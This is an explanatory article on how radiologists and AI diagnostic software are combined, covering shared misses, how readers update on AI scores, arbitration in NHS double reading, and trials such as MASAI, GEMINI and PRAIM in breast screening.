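The human found 160 of the 200 pneumonias (80%) and the AI found 170 (85%). Both found the same 146 (73%). *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* defines the covariance as the share that both tests call positive minus the product of their sensitivities, so c is 0.73 − 0.68 = 0.05. The hospital can also read the sensitivity of "either" from the table, as 184 of 200, or 92%. Even with 200 pneumonias, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%. If one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, collecting 200 takes about 2,000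 X-rays.

The 16 cases that neither reader found are the hardest to count, because nobody had a reason to investigate them. Suppose the hospital orders a CT only when at least one reader reports pneumonia. The 16 cases would then be missing from the data. Sensitivity would appear to be 87% for the human, 92% for the AI and 100% for the "either" rule, and c would be −0.01. The readers would seem to complement each other slightly, when they actually tend to miss the same cases.

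In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI products read 3,902 scans for bleeding in the head. The AI products flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and the second radiologist had also missed 8 of these. This is good evidence that radiologists and AI miss partly different bleeds. But all five readers called 3,517 scans negative, and only the other scans were adjudicated, so the study can't show how many bleeds everyone missed. A hospital can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of the X-rays that both readers called negative and scaling up the result.

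Without paired readings, a hospital can still calculate limits on the sensitivity of "either". *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the largest possible covariance as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product. In the example this is 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12. If the readers overlap at all, the sensitivity of "either" therefore lies between 85% and 97%. At 85%, the human adds nothing to the AI's sensitivity. If a plan only works near 97%, the hospital should measure the overlap before relying on the plan.

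Amoei and colleagues propose a similar audit before a hospital adopts an AI tool. Their paper is conceptual and concerns language models that give diagnoses, but the counting is the same. In their invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest that a site might reject a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. However, even a pair with independent errors would convincingly show that it meets this limit in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Most single hospitals could not run an audit of that size, but they could more realistically limit how many serious diseases both readers miss.

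Whatever the method, the estimate holds only for the software version, operating point and mix of patients that the hospital tested. It also holds only for blinded readings, because a radiologist who anchors on the AI's answer, as some did with the dog X-rays, can make errors that a blinded audit would not find.

### Combining in the radiologist's head

Many hospitals use none of these three rules. They show the radiologist the AI's score and let the radiologist decide how to use it. This is a fourth combination rule, but it has no written formula. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tried to work it out by experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, which first circulated in 2023 and was last revised in August 2026. One of its four authors, Rajpurkar, later argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists.

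In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read past chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford. Each radiologist read cases under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. They gave a probability for each finding and said whether they would treat or follow up. The AI was CheXpert, a research model trained on 224,316 X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues determined the correct answers by averaging the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counting a finding as present if the average was above 50%.

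Most of the radiologists (159) read each case only once. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and the other 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. From the repeated readings, the researchers could see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of a given X-ray. The main analysis covered two broad findings: airspace opacity (a shadow in the lung, which pneumonia can cause) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

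The radiologists had room to improve, since the AI's AUC of 0.85 was better than that of 78% of them. AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's reached 0.88.

The radiologists got no such gain from seeing the AI's probabilities. Their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the correct answers. Clinical history reduced their average distance from the correct answers by 4%. The AI's average effect was close to zero because radiologists did better with it when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it was uncertain.

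Those losses are odd, because a reader who used the information correctly should not do worse for having it. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It works with odds, the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The ideal reader multiplies their own odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's score is in diseased than in healthy patients *whose X-rays look the same to that reader*. The researchers fitted this model to the radiologists' answers:

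log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + d × log(own odds)

For the ideal reader, b and d are both 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists showed the automation neglect that Rajpurkar describes, giving the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

The other error was in the likelihood ratio. The radiologists behaved as if the AI's score were independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray. On individual cases, they made the same mistake a hospital makes when it sets c to zero.

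A hypothetical case shows how the errors combine. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. Across all X-rays, the AI's score is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. If the score were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 1 and the probability to 50%. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 30%. But if, among patients with this sort of shadow, the score is slightly *less* common in those with pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the correct probability is 17%, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate instead of raising it.

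Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, treating the score as independent moves the radiologist's assessment in the wrong direction. In those cases, seeing the AI's result made the radiologists worse, while an ideal reader would have improved. Underweighting can't explain this by itself, because a radiologist who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, losing some of the benefit but doing no worse than before. Training radiologists simply to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, because in these cases they would move further in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, most cases should go to the AI alone or to an unaided radiologist.

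### Objections to the experiment

The study used expert opinions as the correct answers, and the AI's ranking depends heavily on which experts supplied them. When the researchers replaced the panel's answers with the pooled readings of the other participants, the AI fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to the 43rd or 48th, depending on whether those readings had used clinical history. By that standard, giving the AI less weight looks more reasonable. The lack of benefit from showing the AI's result depends less on the standard, since the average effect ranged from a slight improvement to a slight worsening across the alternatives. The two updating errors are less certain than the average effect because they come from a model the researchers had not preregistered.

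The size of the benefit also depends on how one measures it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data for all 15 findings with an AI prediction and counted each answer as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. This is consistent with the original result, because the gain is small and many of the 15 findings are rare and easy to rule out. Martin also found that less accurate radiologists tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. AI can therefore help some radiologists even when the average gain is nearly zero, and 48% of radiologists improved in the original analysis.

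CheXpert dates from 2019, and the participants saw its output only as probabilities. A current product that marks the suspicious area might give radiologists evidence they can check, which could reduce both errors. It could also draw them towards false marks, so the net effect is hard to predict, and the experiment can't show what it would be.

Practice may matter too, because the participants saw 50 example cases before they started, while radiologists in a hospital can learn over months where an AI tends to fail. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed 389 radiologists as a health system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism. They rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. These figures don't show whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had stopped checking as carefully. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected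 about half of the AI's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them. A hospital that shows every radiologist the same score may therefore have a different combination rule for each one.

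## Settling disagreement in double-read screening

Breast screening programmes usually settle disagreements between their two readers by arbitration, but the details vary, even within one country. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) requires two people to read every mammogram but lets each screening centre decide what the second reader can see and which cases go to arbitration. These choices also affect how much changes when AI replaces a reader.

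### How NHS centres differ

The NHS breast screening programme's reporting software has a "blind reading" option, which hides the first reader's opinion from the second. Under the official guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (updated September 2024), centres can choose whether to use it. Even when they do, the second reader may see the first opinion on the paperwork. UK systems also let second readers unblind themselves, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

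*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 43 English centres that screened 1.1 million women between 2012 and 2014. Second readers could normally see the first reader's decision at 23 centres and could not at 14, while six used both methods.

The other choice is which cases to arbitrate. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers recall goes straight to an assessment clinic for further tests. Others arbitrate every recall, even when the readers agree, often to bring down a high recall rate. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly and colleagues describe five NHS services as they worked in about 2016:

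| Service | Second reader sees first decision | Cases sent to arbitration | Arbitration rate | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Disagreements | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | Yes | All recalls | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | Yes | Disagreements | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 4 | No | Disagreements | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 5 | Yes | All recalls | 5.6% | 3.3% |

At the three services that arbitrated only disagreements, roughly 65% to 78% of recalled women went to the clinic without arbitration, so it is important that the two readers' agreement is real.

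Second readers seem to copy some of the first reader's recalls, but not normal readings. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the second reader did the same 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision, and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had called the mammogram normal, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the decision. Centres that arbitrate only disagreements won't review a copied recall, but centres that arbitrate every recall may still catch it.

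The final recall rate was 3.96% where second readers were blinded to the first reader's decision and 4.16% where they were not, while the cancer detection rate was about the same. Some of the difference in recall may reflect differences between centres, because first readers, who have no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. But the six centres that used both methods showed a similar pattern, so differences between centres probably don't explain all of it.

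Most disputed mammograms don't show cancer. In *Arbitration cancers*, Garnett (2011) audited 5,635 arbitrations of disagreements between human readers at a screening service around Coventry. Arbitrators recalled 27% of the women, and 128 had cancer, about one in every 44 arbitrations. Deciding these cases is hard even for experienced readers. In Danish data from *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators recalled 91.2% of the women with cancer but cleared only 52.5% of those without. The arbiter in the earlier pneumonia example was much better at clearing healthy patients, and cleared 90% of the disputed ones.

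Arbitrators never see the cancers that both readers miss. To find more cancers, a programme therefore needs a reader who flags cancers the current readers miss, and arbitrators who uphold those flags.

### AI in the second reader's place

Screening programmes can use AI to decide how many people read each mammogram, as in the Swedish MASAI trial that Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. A simpler change is to replace the second human reader with AI.

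*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested that change on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. The AI came from Google, which also employs several of the researchers. The AI could not process 4,354 cases, mostly because it only accepts cases with exactly four images and no breast implants. After a few more exclusions for poor records, 45,602 women remained.

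The researchers compared two workflows on the same women. The human arm kept both original readers' decisions, while the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Applying each centre's arbitration rule produced 8,732 arbitrations across the two arms. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, made new decisions on all of them, so the human arm did not have the advantage of its original arbitration decisions.

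Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one before seeing the previous readers' decisions. In the human arm, they then saw both readers' notes and diagrams. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes around suspicious areas, but no AI scores.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The study met its goal of showing that the AI arm was non-inferior, meaning no more than five percentage points worse on either measure. Five points is a generous margin for specificity, because a drop that large would more than double the number of healthy women recalled. But the measured differences were far smaller than five points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on such a wide margin.

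Sensitivity is below 50%, which is low for a screening programme, because Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. That period covers the three-year gap between screens plus some delay. Of their 723 cancers, the original screen detected 352 and the next screen detected 235. The other 136 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The misses probably include many later cancers that no reader could have found, because they were invisible or not yet present at the time of the first mammogram.

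The choice of follow-up can greatly change how good a reader appears. Kelly and colleagues evaluated the same Google system across all five services and found a sensitivity of 54.1% with 39 months of follow-up, but 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that the original screen had detected. Vendor and study figures as far apart as 90% and 50% can therefore describe the same software.

Long follow-up is still worthwhile because a study that counts only screen-detected cancers can't show whether AI would have found a cancer earlier than people did. By definition, the original human readers found every cancer in that group.

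The AI arm needed half as many first and second reads. The reduction was 46% when counting the women whose images the AI could not process, because they would still need two human readers. But arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at centre 1 (142%) and from 2,558 to 3,125 at centre 2 (22%).

Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 already arbitrated every recall. At centre 2, the AI could add arbitrations only by flagging mammograms that the first reader had called normal. At centre 1, it also added them by disagreeing with first readers' recalls. The cancer counts suggest that these are services 1 and 2 in the table above, where second readers could see the first decision. If so, the human second readers at centre 1 had probably copied some recalls that the AI, reading independently, did not make.

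An arbitration takes longer than an ordinary read. Warren and colleagues assume it uses as much staff time as five reads and report time savings of 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. But with the same weighting, their published counts give savings of only about 33% and 34%, and including the women the AI couldn't process would lower these further. Kelly and colleagues used the same weighting in the five-service simulation and included such women. They found that total reading time fell by 32.1%, despite the 60.3% rise in arbitrations. About a third is therefore a better planning figure than 46%, though the actual saving depends on how long arbitrations take locally.

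### The cancers that arbitrators dismissed

The small difference in final sensitivity hides a much larger one before arbitration. The table counts a cancer as found before arbitration if either reader recalled the woman:

| Cancers | Two human readers, before | Two human readers, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 screen-detected | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
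| 136 interval | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| 235 next-round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 473 women with cancer and the human arm 403. After arbitration, the totals were 356 and 347, which reduced the AI arm's lead from 70 to nine.

The gain estimated in the five-service study may also shrink at arbitration. Kelly and colleagues estimated that using AI as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7% to 20.2%, depending on the arbitration rule. They had no new arbitration decisions, so they could model only which cancers would reach arbitration or the clinic. The 70 extra cancers in the AI arm were a gain of about 17%, very close to their estimate, but arbitration reduced that gain to under 3%.

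Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 13 were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening round. The AI had not always found the cancer, so the arbitrators did not reject a better reading in all 93 cases.

Expert readers had recorded where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had failed to mark the right place in 36 of those 84. Warren and colleagues still count these as correct AI recalls because the women turned out to have cancer. But the arbitrators saw a box around something else, and they may have been right that it was harmless. If they had recalled one of these women, the clinic might have examined the wrong spot and reassured her.

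RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* also describes how scoring whole examinations can inflate an algorithm's sensitivity. In the London data, the AI alone recalled 27% of the women with interval cancers, but 16% when the researchers also required it to mark the cancer in the right place.

In the other 48 women, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer. In 24, it had marked nothing else, and these are the clearest cases of a correct finding that arbitrators didn't accept. Another 20 had extra boxes in the wrong places, and four had more than one cancer, of which the AI marked only one. Extra boxes may well have weakened the arbitrators' confidence, since the 93 women for whom the AI was overruled averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all the women with cancer.

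Earlier mammograms probably mattered too. About 75% of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Arbitrators could see that a suspicious area had not changed in three years, whereas the AI analysed only the current images. A lack of change is good evidence against cancer in most women, but some of these women had cancer.

Telling arbitrators to accept more AI recalls would be a poor remedy, because they also overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer. Recalling every woman they dismissed against the AI's advice would have meant 2,400 more recalls to find at most 93 cancers, or one in 26. Among the women they did recall in the AI arm, one in five had cancer.

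The study's limits could have skewed its results in either direction. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and most said at the end that they only "somewhat trusted" it. With practice, they might learn which boxes deserve a second look. They also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, which may have made them more or less willing to recall.

### AI as an extra check after human reading

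A programme can also keep both human readers and then use AI to look for cancers they missed. NHS Grampian in Scotland tried this in 2023 in the GEMINI study, which de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Unlike the London study, GEMINI changed some women's care.

Two people read each mammogram in the usual way, and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's marks on the image. These senior readers were told to recall women for subtle changes as well as obvious ones.

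Among 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the human readers had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check added about 10%. In four of the 11 cases, an arbitrator had already decided against recall during ordinary arbitration. The senior readers reversed those decisions either because they saw the AI's mark or because they looked again.

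The check added modestly to the workload, increasing human reads by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. Most reviews (63%) took no more than 30 seconds. Reviewers most often dismissed a flag because nothing had changed since the earlier mammogram (53.6% of dismissals). Another 30.2% of dismissed flags showed benign features, and 7.0% showed calcium in blood vessels. The AI in this study did not use earlier mammograms either, so a version that did might spare reviewers much of this work.

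Some of the 1,290 dismissed women may also have had cancer. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to find out, so GEMINI has no figure comparable to the 93 overruled cancers in London.

When AI is used as an extra check, women still get ordinary double reading if their images don't reach it. This happened to 4,992 women because of an old fault in the hospital's software. If the AI had been the second reader, each of them would have had only one reading until somebody noticed the fault.

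GEMINI also reports a workload saving of up to 31%, but this comes from a simulation that combines the extra check with a rule removing the second human reader when the first reader and the AI both call the mammogram normal. When used live, the extra check alone increased the workload.

### How panels treat flags that only the AI raised

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm allows a direct comparison of AI and human flags. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which included 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. They could see all the AI's scores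 and outlines.

This design let the researchers work out what different pairs of readers would have achieved. One radiologist plus AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The pair with AI sent 21% more mammograms to the panel, but 4% fewer women were recalled. All three readers together led to 269 diagnoses. As in GEMINI, adding AI to two human readers found more cancers than replacing one of them with AI.

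Subtracting the two-radiologist totals from the three-reader totals isolates the women whom only the AI had flagged:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist | 4,104 | 1,629 (40%) | 250 (15%) |
| AI only | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 (22%) |

The panels rarely acted on an AI-only flag, but when they did, they were more likely to find cancer. The Scottish results were similar. Reviewers recalled 4% of the AI-only cases, and 20% of the women they recalled had cancer.

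Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the panels were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. That is plausible, but two negative readings are also evidence against cancer, and a panel should take them into account, so the low recall rate alone doesn't prove bias.

The higher cancer yield makes the explanation more convincing. If the panels had applied the same standard to every flag, the yields among the women they recalled might have been similar. A yield of 22% against 15% suggests that they wanted stronger evidence before acting on the AI alone. But these averages can't show how likely cancer was in the women whom a panel only just decided not to recall. The trial did not biopsy those women, so follow-up is needed to find out.

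The comparison is also uneven because the first row includes mammograms that both radiologists had flagged. A later analysis of the trial, covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, compared AI flags with flags from one of the two radiologists. Panels recalled the radiologist's cases more often, but cancer was again more common among the recalled cases that the AI had flagged.

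The AI's mark was in the right place in all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged. This isn't directly comparable with the London result, which looks much worse, because the Stockholm panels had already accepted these 19 marks, whereas the London arbitrators had rejected theirs. Marks that an expert accepts are more likely to be in the right place.

The Stockholm panels always knew what both radiologists had decided, even in cases the researchers later counted towards "one radiologist plus AI". If a programme replaced one radiologist with AI, its panel would see one negative human reading instead of two when only the AI had flagged a case. The panel might then recall more women, and perhaps find more cancers, than the trial suggests.

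### What a programme has to decide

Of the 46 English centres in the trial behind the Cooper and colleagues study, 13 used a single third reader to settle disagreements and 33 used a group. Under the NHS guidance, a single arbitrator or panel leader should work in the assessment clinics and read at least 5,000 cases a year, and the screening director should approve the appointment.

AI can therefore save time for one group of staff but add work for another. Some services let radiographers do ordinary reads but not arbitrations. If AI removes half the reads and more than doubles the arbitrations, as at centre 1, senior readers may end up busier. Arbitration by a panel adds further work. In the GEMINI simulation, the saving fell from 31% with one arbitrator to 25% with two and 19% with three.

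A programme should also decide whether the first reader may sit on the panel. The Stockholm trial had no rule against it. If AI is the second reader and flags a mammogram that the first reader called normal, the first reader would be judging a challenge to their own decision, with no other human reading to consider. Replacing them on the panel is safer, though this may be difficult for a small centre.

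Arbitrators need the earlier mammograms, which often decide the case and which the AI may not have used. They also need to see where the AI's marks are, because "recall" without a location gives them nothing to check. The London system showed boxes without scores. Warren and colleagues suggest labelling each box with a confidence value and the type of abnormality, such as a mass or calcification. No one has tested whether this would help arbitrators catch more of the 48 cancers that the AI marked correctly. The Stockholm panels had scores and still recalled few women whom only the AI had flagged.

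The order in which readers see the images and other readings also matters. The London arbitrators looked at the images before they saw anyone's opinion, which is a simple protection against anchoring. In a trial deployment at two London services, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI finished its reading a median of 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reader took about two days. The AI result will therefore usually exist before anyone opens the case, so the software has to hide it until the first reader has recorded a decision, to protect that reader from anchoring too.

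Whether to tell arbitrators that a flag came from AI is less clear. Concealing the source might stop them from holding AI flags to a stricter standard. But arbitrators who don't know the source can't allow for the AI's weaknesses, such as overcalling calcifications, and Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers corrected more errors when they knew who had read first. The source would also be hard to conceal, because human readers leave handwritten notes and diagrams while the AI leaves boxes. Disclosure seems the better default, provided that the programme tracks how often arbitrators recall women on AI-only and human-only flags, how many of the recalled women have cancer, and how many of the others develop it later.

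The AI's threshold affects how many disputes there are. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used Norwegian data to simulate an AI system set to flag as many mammograms as the average radiologist did. The share going to consensus still rose from 8.8% to 10.4%, presumably because the AI flagged different women. In another scenario, it rose to 14.2%.

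A stricter AI threshold reduces the number of extra reviews but can miss cancers. In GEMINI, a higher setting would have cut the extra reviews from 1,345 to 896 and the recalls from 55 to 45, but it would have missed one of the 11 cancers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a woman in the Stockholm trial who had a 6-millimetre invasive cancer that neither radiologist flagged. Her AI score was 54 and the threshold was 53.4, so a slightly higher threshold would have left the cancer unflagged.

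Fewer flags might also make readers take each one more seriously. In the German PRAIM study (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), the AI triggered a safety alert in only 1.5% of examinations, and radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw. That alert worked differently from an AI second reader, so the comparison is only suggestive.

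A threshold that works on old images may not work on new ones. The Stockholm researchers chose theirs on mammograms from 2012 to 2015, aiming to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists would, and found 4% more. In the London deployment, Kelly and colleagues had set the threshold on images from around 2016, but by 2023 the centres had newer machines and their human readers had become more selective. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI was running silently, so it did not affect anyone's care.

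After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first readers' and the predicted number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the human-only level. At the first service, the AI's rate fell to 6.7%, two points above the human rate of 4.7%. At the second, where the human rate was also 4.7%, the AI's rate was still 10%, so that service would have needed another adjustment before the AI could start sending cases to arbitration.

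## Sending different cases to different readers

Double reading assigns two readers to every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women screened don't have cancer. A programme can instead use an AI score to send likely normal cases to fewer people. This is a form of the case allocation that Rajpurkar and Topol recommend, and Swedish researchers have tested one version in a large randomised trial.

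### From score to reader

The Swedish trial, called MASAI, shows how routing works. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure:

1. Software called Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its calibration should put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. The threshold for a second reader lies between 9 and 10. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
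3. The radiologists see the score in the reading list and next to the image. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marks suspicious areas, but the radiologists switch the marks on only at the end of their reading.
4. The software labels roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. If the software can't process an examination, the woman gets ordinary double reading.

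Handling failed analyses is easy to forget when setting up a workflow. The software failed on 342 examinations in the trial. A hospital system has to distinguish "no result" from "nothing found", because otherwise it could treat a failed analysis as a low score and assign the woman one fewer reader.

The threshold also needs checking on local images. The calibration implied that 10% of the women would score 10, but only 7.2% did, so fewer women than expected got a second reader. The NHS deployment in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* instead produced far more flags than planned. With routing, such an error changes how many people look at each woman's images.

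### What the MASAI trial found

The researchers randomly assigned women at four screening sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading, and analysed 105,915 of them. Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues added the interval cancers in 2026, after two years of follow-up:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
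| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Little work shifted to arbitration, unlike in London, where AI replaced the second reader. The AI's result in MASAI did not count as a separate decision, so it couldn't create a formal disagreement with the radiologist. The published totals are consistent with counting each consensus meeting as two readings. Even if each meeting took as long as five readings, the saving would still be about 42%.

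The main question was whether removing the second reader would cause more cancers to be missed. The trial's non-inferiority margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just inside the margin, so the trial shows that interval cancers did not rise much. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the best single estimate, but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so the trial does not establish whether interval cancers fell.

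The AI group's higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives a confidence interval for the difference whose most favourable end is 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 37 in total. So at least half of the extra cancers found at screening would probably not have surfaced within two years.

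Some of the extra cancers were presumably ones that the next screen would have found at a larger size. Others might never have harmed the woman, so finding them would be overdiagnosis. The types of cancer favour earlier detection over overdiagnosis, because 53 of the extra 76 were invasive and most of those were small. The lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a cancer still confined to the milk ducts, also did not increase. Results from the next screening round would help to settle this.

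### What MASAI cannot separate

The AI in MASAI removed the second reader for about 92% of the women, showed radiologists how risky each case was, marked suspicious areas and prompted recalls at the top of the risk scale. No group in the trial had only the routing or only the marks. The marks may well have helped radiologists find many extra cancers while the loss of a second reader missed a few, but the trial can only show the net result. Its results therefore can't be assumed to hold for a programme that uses the routing without the marks.

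Hernström and colleagues intended the visible score to introduce a "beneficial bias", with radiologists less inclined to recall low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. This deliberate anchoring helps if the score is right, but if a cancer gets a score of 2, only one radiologist reads the image, and that radiologist expects to find nothing.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with the extra-high-risk label, the top of the scale, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. The false-positive rate stayed level at least partly because they dismissed so many of the AI's findings.

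Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were also learning to use the AI as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives the interim result for the first 80,033 women, when the AI group's detection rate was 1.2 times the control group's. For the whole trial, it was 1.29 times. Chance could also explain a change of this size.

The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in a country with low recall rates. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. That experience matters especially because most women had their mammograms read by only one radiologist.

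### PRAIM: two readers, with a tag and an alert

The German PRAIM study kept two human readers for every woman and used AI to change how they read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers the study's 461,818 women, who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company that employs some of the researchers.

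The software put a "normal" tag in the reading list on the 57% of examinations that the AI rated least suspicious. It also provided a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read such an examination without any marks. If they called it normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, which the radiologist could accept or reject.

For suspicious cases, this order protects the radiologist's first judgement and still gives a second chance. The tag does not protect that judgement, because the radiologist knows about it before opening the images.

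Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The 204 is better treated as an upper limit on the cancers that readers would otherwise have missed, although the paper asserts that they would have missed them all. Every woman had another reader, who might have flagged the cancer anyway, and for more than half of the women in the AI group that reader was not using the AI.

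After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern in this study than in MASAI. The study had no interval-cancer results when it was published.

The results depend heavily on the adjustment, because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and the examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used it. The researchers learned during the study that some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom, and because marks made in different viewers were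 awkward to show together at a consensus conference. This switching left the control group with more of the suspicious cases.

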